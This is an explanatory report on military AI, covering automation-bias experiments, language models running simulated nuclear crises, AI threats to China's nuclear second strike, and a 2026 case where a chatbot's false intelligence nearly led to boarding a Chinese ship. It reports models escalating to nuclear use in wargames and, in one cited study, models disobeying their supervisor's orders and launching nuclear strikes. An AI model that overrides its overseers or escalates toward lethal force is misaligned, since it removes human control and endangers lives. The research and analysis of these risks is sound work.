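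The calming effect of drones and the danger of machine speed can both be real. The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games came from people who had time to consider a loss and decide against retaliation. Weapons that automatically return fire remove that decision, which is the danger in the formal models of speed and first strikes. If a Chinese missile destroys an American drone and officers in Hawaii discuss how to respond, the fact that the drone had no crew may help prevent escalation. But if the drone belongs to a swarm that attacks the launcher within seconds, the first exchange ends before the officers can decide whether to retaliate.

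### How far people trust a machine's advice

A person who makes the final decision can still follow a machine too readily. Researchers call this automation bias and distinguish it from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people rely too much or too little on algorithms. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, then received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answers.

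People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course in AI could therefore make some officers worse at using it, by giving them confidence before they understand its limits. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

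Later evidence casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public was a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

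Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain part of it. The cadets took the test in May 2025, almost two years after Horowitz and Kahn had published the results for the public, and many people had become familiar with chatbots in between. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and they typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. The result is encouraging about how future officers think in a classroom, but it is weaker evidence of how a tired targeting officer would think weeks into a war.

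Surveys of military attitudes have similar results. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military groups trust AI in principle but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These surveys record what people say they would want, but an officer who believes that someone should check every target may still stop checking after the software has been right two hundred times in a row.

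Research outside the armed forces suggests that this is a real danger. A review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Suppose one tool makes 10 mistakes in every 100 answers, and a wary officer catches 8 of them, leaving 2. A better tool makes only 3 mistakes, but the officer has stopped checking and misses all 3, so more errors remain than with the worse tool.

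### Language models in charge of simulated countries

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can advise on far broader questions than whether an aircraft is hostile. Researchers have put them in charge of simulated countries to see what they would recommend.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues reported the first widely cited result in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations.

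Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. All built up their armed forces. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4-Base chose nuclear attacks 7 percent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks were rare among the other models. They made up about 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

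The study's counts of violent and nuclear actions are more informative than its escalation score. The score adds up points for everything a nation did, with −2 for a de-escalating action, 4 for military posturing and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation that makes one conciliatory move and one show of force therefore scores +2. Models that take more actions also score higher. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violent acts, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 despite violent attacks and a few nuclear ones. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions.

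Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced a US carrier group. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. After that, the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by simulating whole teams of experts.

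Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled people less. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. The simulated team members hardly argued, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the decisions.

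The experts often escalated too. Of the expert teams that began with de-escalating choices, 65 percent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The experts' choices depended on how China behaved, but not measurably on how accurate the AI weapon was or how well its crew had trained. People may give too little weight to an autonomous weapon's reliability, even when they have been briefed on it. With only 48 teams, however, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

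All of those models are now out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which other models have since overtaken. He had them play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each of 329 turns, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

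In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on the battlefield, so a side could pass the threshold with a threat alone. Full-scale nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases a random "accident" in the game pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

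Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 passed the nuclear threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a time limit. A planner who had tested it only in open-ended games would have considered it cautious.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and others of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In the study's simulations, some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce this risk.

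### Why the results differ so much

Two studies from August 2026 help explain these results, partly because both tested GPT-5.2 again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. Some of the co-authors work at Scale AI, which develops military AI for the US government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate.

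| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 76 escalation scenarios with five options, from no escalation to nuclear use | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached the nuclear threshold in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis of 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | One final move, with instructions to win and no possible retaliation | Recommended a nuclear launch in all 90 runs |

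The units differ, since a long game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question. Even so, the results depend heavily on the design of the test, and the range from under 2 percent to 100 percent is too wide to support any general statement about how warlike GPT-5.2 is.

The scoring in Payne's games is part of the reason. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, which decided the winner. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had passed the threshold of nuclear use. These rules rewarded escalation and gave a side that was losing on the last turn little reason to hold back. They also make the lack of concessions less surprising, because a side that made a concession lost territory and gained nothing. But the rules don't fully explain the results, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself in an open-ended crisis, neither side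 went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns.

Prompts can also push models toward escalation. One of Payne's scenarios told the models that whichever side struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Another acknowledged the taboo on nuclear weapons and then said that all options had to be considered. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation with China. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have put that above everything else.

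A prompt can also make a model less likely to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it launched no nuclear attacks. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent.

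Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict military use of language models are premature. Their evidence, ten runs per setting with one small model, is too limited to support that conclusion. They also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, so they could not distinguish wise restraint from giving in. If a few dozen words can make a model much less aggressive, different wording could presumably make it more aggressive, and an officer in a hurry may write it unintentionally.

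The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that training also matters. Rivera and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models learn to escalate from books and articles on international relations, which focus more on how conflicts grow than on how they end. Touchent's results are some indirect evidence that training text has an influence. In one scenario, the model's side was far enough ahead to win without a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English, but in none of the 30 runs in Japanese.

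Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This is plausible, but Touchent could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. In the same English scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, so developers' choices can matter as much as the wording of a question.

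The lack of real stakes affects all these studies. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model may treat such a game only as something to win. Human players also know they are in a game, but they bring fear and moral habits to it. In a history of early computer war games at RAND, John Emery found that replacing people with computers led to more nuclear use, which he attributed partly to the absence of empathy and moral judgement. Telling a model that its actions are real, as Rivera and colleagues did, does not necessarily reproduce human restraint.

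### Using models for advice

None of this research supports letting a language model decide whether to attack. Jensen and colleagues note that the United States and China have both said humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces are much more likely to use models to summarise reports, draft options and compare courses of action. The experiments are relevant to that work because the person deciding may see only the options the model has prepared.

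A model can shift a staff's discussion without recommending a nuclear strike. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, nuclear use was always rare, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent of answers to the escalation questions, depending on the model. A staff that often sees a nuclear threat on its list of options may come to regard it as ordinary. A model that behaved like those in Payne's games might also leave every concession off the list without the commander knowing.

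Fixed lists of answers can also hide compromises. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues allowed models to answer "None of the above". The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control cases, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Officers should therefore ask a model open questions before asking it to choose from a list.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see it, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating important questions would show officers how much the advice varies, but it would also let someone who wants a particular answer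 keep asking until it appears.

A model's answers can be consistent without being sound. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, mixing nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 percent of the questions. PLA units have sought DeepSeek's models, so this weakness could affect Chinese military staffs too.

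Chinese models had both the lowest and highest rates of choosing nuclear threats or strikes in the study, at 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM, so the results do not show that Chinese models are more dangerous in general. All the questions were in English. Touchent also tested French, Portuguese and Japanese, but not Chinese. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how DeepSeek would answer a PLA officer in Chinese.

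The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the changes in wording that Jensen and colleagues tested. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of the difference may reflect real doctrine. In the follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But an American officer who asks a model to predict North Korea's next move may get a stereotype that looks like analysis. An earlier study by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found that older models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That study measured escalation more broadly, but the different result is a reason to retest each new model.

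In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's advice. A military staff could take the same precaution, which would give it a record of its independent judgement and help it notice if it always gave way to the software. But this takes time, and armed forces buy such tools largely to save time. The tools can also leave far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

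The experiment most relevant to this use would compare the decisions of officers advised by a language model during a crisis game with those of officers who had no such help. Jensen and colleagues list research on people working with models as future work, along with a human baseline for their own questions. For now, the evidence on automation bias comes mainly from studies of aircraft identification, and the evidence on models' advice comes from tests that included no officer who could reject it.

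## AI and the survival of China's nuclear forces

Under its nuclear strategy, China aims to remain able to retaliate against a nuclear attack, unlike the opponent that the language models faced in Touchent's experiment. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it relies on enough of them surviving a first strike to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. This capability is threatened by counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them.

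AI could make China less confident that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, even if AI plays no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 that humans should control those decisions, but the agreement does not cover software that finds missile launchers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that autonomy in conventional weapons could undermine stability if those weapons threatened a country's ability to retaliate.

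### What would have to survive

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700, of which nearly 1,800 are deployed, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. About 34 warheads might be on missiles, according to an uncertain estimate by Kristensen (2026). China has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, including 320 new silos in three northern desert fields and trucks that can leave their bases and hide.

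Nobody outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 do, while SIPRI (2026) says hundreds. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos.

The DF-26, the missile that can reach Guam, creates a risk of inadvertent escalation because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect their bases. An autonomous drone sent to do this might destroy a nuclear weapon even though no American had decided to attack China's nuclear forces. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits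 its nuclear forces.

### Finding a moving launcher

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives away at 60 km/h, or one kilometre a minute. After ten minutes unseen, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). After one minute, the area is about 3 square kilometres. The table also gives the minimum number of nuclear warheads needed to cover each area, assuming each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres.

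| Time since the last sighting | Possible area | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 12 |
| 16 minutes | 804 sq km | 29 |
| 25 minutes | 1,963 sq km | 70 |

AI could shorten the search for a Chinese mobile missile launcher by sorting through satellite images much faster than people can, but the launcher can keep moving until the weapon arrives. If analysis takes 10 minutes and the missile's flight takes 15, the launcher has 25 minutes to move. Software that cuts the analysis to one minute reduces the total to 16 minutes, which shrinks the area where the launcher could be by 59 percent. If the flight took no time, the same software would shrink that area by 99 percent. To do better than 59 percent, the attacker would have to redirect the missile in flight or send a weapon that can search for the launcher on its own. A drone could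 do that, but it would have to survive Chinese air defences for hundreds of kilometres.

The circle overstates the area an attacker must cover in some places, because a heavy launcher needs a firm road. In a valley with a single road, a launcher that has driven for ten minutes could be anywhere along 20 kilometres of road, which would take about four warheads to cover instead of twelve.

Following a launcher continuously would avoid the search, but it is hard to do for long. If the attacker's sensors have a 99 percent chance of keeping the launcher in view each minute, the chance of an unbroken track over an hour is only 55 percent. Cloud blocks cameras, and although radar satellites work through cloud, mountains can hide a launcher from them. A launcher can also drive into a tunnel with several exits, and the attacker would have to watch all of them.

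Ordinary traffic and decoys also make launchers harder to find. In an area with 100 launchers and 10,000 heavy trucks, software that recognised 99 percent of the launchers and mistook 1 percent of the trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 100 trucks. About half of its alerts would be wrong. Decoys would be harder to reject than trucks because they are built to look like launchers.

Tracking matters most in a crisis. The commentator pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that China keeps its mobile launchers in their garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker knows to look. A surprise attack would therefore need little tracking. Kristensen and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely and expect that rising tension would give China time to put warheads on its missiles and disperse them. Leaving the launchers in garrison during a crisis would expose them,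 but moving them out could look to Washington like preparation for an attack.

### Destroying nearly everything at once

A successful first strike would have to destroy almost every weapon, because one surviving missile could destroy an American city. If China had dispersed 100 mobile launchers and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, that chance would be only 37 percent. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack that cut off many launchers from their commanders could make the odds worse for China, while cloud cover could save dozens of launchers at once.

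The attacker would have to hit the silos at the same time as the truck-mounted missiles. The silos' positions are public, so finding them takes no AI. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 new silos would use 640 of the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States has deployed. AI might help work out which silos are empty. The cameras and radars that search for trucks cannot detect submarines deep under water.

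Better tracking of China's nuclear forces threatens China more when the United States also has missile defences, since it could reduce the warheads that survive a first strike to a number those defences can handle. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success, according to pimpale, who calls this grossly inadequate. That is true against a full Chinese attack, but if only five warheads survived a first strike, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each. It would then have about a 99 percent chance of stopping all five, assuming the interceptors succeed or fail independently and China uses no decoys. If 20 survived, it could fire only two at each, and about four warheads would get through.

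Kristensen and colleagues conclude that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not prevent China from retaliating with some of its missiles. That is a strong argument against attempting a first strike, but it may not fully reassure Beijing, which also has to judge whether an American president might believe a first strike could prevent retaliation.

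### What Chinese researchers fear

For a New York Times review published on 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley examined more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. The researchers worry that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's missiles, and that China may fall behind in using the technology, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a report from Taiwan's udn. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears any weapon could be attacked as soon as it leaves its hiding place.

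Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Times that these risks carry considerable weight in Chinese strategic thinking. Sun described a combined threat from AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence, which is more plausible than a threat from AI alone.

In the review, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by building AI and other technologies into its decision systems, as La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports. This is a Chinese hypothesis about what might become possible. American officers want AI to speed up decisions but insist that a person will always be in or on the loop, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. In January 2025, nuclear command and control was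 still off-limits to the US military's experiments with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025).

A faster decision would also help a first strike less than the figure suggests. A government planning a first strike can take days to decide, and only the search for moving launchers has to be quick. A president under attack has a limited time to decide, set largely by how long the incoming missiles take to arrive. AI can't extend that time, though faster analysis could leave more of it for thinking.

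Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a study for SIPRI, traces the fear back further. It surveys open sources and does not test whether any system works. One source is a 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who argued that even if AI only made retaliation less credible, rather than impossible, leaders on both sides would feel more pressure to strike first. Some of the Chinese writing is more hopeful. Chen and Zhu also suggested that better reconnaissance could give distrustful rivals more reliable information, and a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more accurate.

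Concern about the survival of nuclear forces predates today's AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Zhang Yan, of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in March 2018 that conventional precision weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. A month later, Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a similar warning from experts convened by RAND. But Saalman notes that Chinese researchers draw heavily on Western writing, so agreement between Chinese and American experts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

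Policy is also hard to infer from such publications. *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* (Kulacki, 2024) made this point about an earlier Times report on Chinese nuclear thinking. Satellite images prove that China is building silos, but its reasons are harder to establish, and interpreting texts is less objective than looking at pictures. The number of studies in Buckley's review shows that many Chinese researchers take the threat seriously, but not how seriously Xi takes it.

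### How China could respond, and how Washington might react

China could build more warheads and silos so that more would survive any given attack, and it is already doing so. The expansion has alarmed American officials. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as calling its pace "breathtaking". Trump predicted in 2025 that China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons within five years, but Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence for this. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection its recent reports have dropped, and even that number would be less than half the current American stockpile.

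SIPRI reports that American supporters of a larger arsenal want to put more warheads on existing missiles in response to China. The treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads expired in February 2026, so it no longer prevents this. Extra American warheads would make it easier to target China's silos, and the security dilemma is that this would give Beijing another reason to expand its own arsenal.

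Submarines could give China a nuclear reserve that is hard to find. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. From waters near China, the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced the JL-2 with the longer-range JL-3. The US Navy would probably respond by following China's missile submarines more closely. In a war over Taiwan, it might also sink a missile submarine by mistake while hunting the submarines that threaten its aircraft carriers.

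The United States has a similar fear about its own missile submarines. Saalman describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose these submarines. The report suggested mobile land-based missiles as a possible supplement, but Chinese experts fear that AI will make missiles of that type easier to find.

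A third option is launch on warning, firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The PLA calls this an "early warning counterstrike". CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from a research centre at Livermore, counts China's growing interest in it as a real change in Chinese policy. The Pentagon says that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025 and that its missile forces practise such launches. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The account did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

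Launch on warning would make China's nuclear forces depend less on hiding and more on accurate sensors. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war. According to Clubic, two PLA institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions along the chain of command. Launch on warning would also require China to keep more warheads on its missiles, which Washington could mistake for preparation to strike first.

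Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that China has adopted a policy of launching on warning. China could also use the silos and satellites to disperse and launch its forces quickly during a crisis, without firing on a warning alone. The United States and Russia both have forces that can launch before an attack arrives, and they describe this as stabilising. A larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders calmer, because they would worry less about losing it.

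Chen and Zhu proposed responses that need no extra warheads, such as strengthening silos, deceiving the enemy and using AI to generate misleading data. They also suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, which would be much more dangerous in a crisis because the United States might take the loss of a satellite as the start of a nuclear attack. Decoys and stronger silos should alarm Washington least, because they protect China's missiles without adding to the number that threaten the United States.

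### The sceptical case

No public evidence shows that the United States can track China's mobile launchers continuously, with or without AI. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the Times review does not demonstrate such tracking and includes no official statement from Beijing. CSET found that Chinese experts had overestimated American military AI, sometimes by relying on outdated projections, and compared their fears to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. American intelligence has made the same kind of mistake about China. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s.

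Such fears are hard to correct. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute argues that a breakthrough in AI is unlikely to be detectable in a similar way. The United States could not easily prove that it cannot track launchers, and it would be reluctant to reveal how close it is to being able to.

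China's build-up also has other causes. Xi began expanding the arsenal about a decade ago, and work on the three silo fields started in March 2020, well before the recent surge in AI. The Pentagon reported that warhead production slowed in 2024, when AI was advancing quickly. This is only weak evidence that China is not rushing to keep ahead of American AI, because a plutonium shortage could explain the slowdown.

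Missile defence is a more established concern. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in The New Republic, criticised an American missile defence policy for including attacks on missiles before launch, arguing that China and Russia would not accept Washington's description of this as defensive. Zhao (2024) argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that for China's leaders, a stable relationship means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of their political system. If so, proof that AI cannot find China's launchers would not be enough to stop its nuclear build-up.

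Some threats to China's second strike are domestic. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. Kristensen and colleagues later saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. A faulty lid can prevent a missile launch just as an American strike can, and China can fix it without alarming anyone.

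## Errors and close calls in real operations

Unlike experiments on automation bias, where no lives are at stake, real operations show how people respond to a machine's mistakes in wartime, although the public record is limited. On 18 September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described the case most relevant to the United States and China, in which a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

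### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and a former senior official said the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

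The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the components or misread something ambiguous, such as a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses. A human specialist might also have misread ambiguous information.

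The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. The report presumably had no clear label disclosing the use of AI, because officials discovered only later that AI had helped produce it.

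Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's error and called off the boarding.

Nobody has explained publicly why they looked at the evidence. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information on which checks the report went through beforehand. If they looked because a rule required it before any boarding, that rule would probably catch the next error too, but if they looked because one officer had doubts, the next error might get through.

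Several people had already handled the report by then, so having humans in the loop was not enough until one of them went back to the evidence. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. The slow pace of the operation also helped, because aircraft have to reach a ship and a boarding team has to prepare, which left time to recheck the evidence.

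Having a second analyst check a report helps less if both analysts rely on the same AI model. Suppose each analyst wrongly accepts a false report 10 percent of the time. If they work independently, both accept it only 1 percent of the time. If both ask the same model and it repeats its error, both accept it close to 10 percent of the time. An essay summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* raises this problem for American intelligence agencies, which will probably use the same few models and could mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

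### How good the evidence is

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. Two of them described the preparations for boarding, and one of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's article at length. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other articles repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it.

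Some outlets also changed CNN's account. TechRadar wrote in its headline that the ship was carrying "nuclear arms", and it attributed the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two people, although both came from the same person. RadarOnline's *AI Military Mishap Fuels Fears of Accidental Global Conflict* (2026), published in late October, describes armed fighter jets setting out to "board and destroy" the ship, which CNN did not report. It also places the encounter amid that autumn's debate over AI safety, so readers could easily think it happened several months later than it did.

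The claim that the boarding would have started a war is one source's opinion. American officials made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when they insisted that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because China had agreed to the 1993 search, while an armed boarding during a war could have led to shooting if anyone had resisted.

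Rivalry with China may have indirectly contributed to the 2026 error. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI, in case it has to fight China. Hegseth's AI strategy came out only a few months before the incident, and more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, some senior intelligence officials think AI has pressured analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources also said that young analysts trusted the tools too readily.

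The analyst would probably have had a chatbot even without competition from China, since offices of every kind were adopting them. Competition may, more plausibly, have led the Pentagon to distribute the tools before agreeing on how to check their answers. CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. But large organisations often buy software before they write rules for it, and nothing published so far shows that anyone skipped a check because of China.

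### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify targets and fire at them with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored description of one. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air.

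A person was in the loop throughout, but the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and little to go on except the system's classification. They fired on the Tornado. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

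The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

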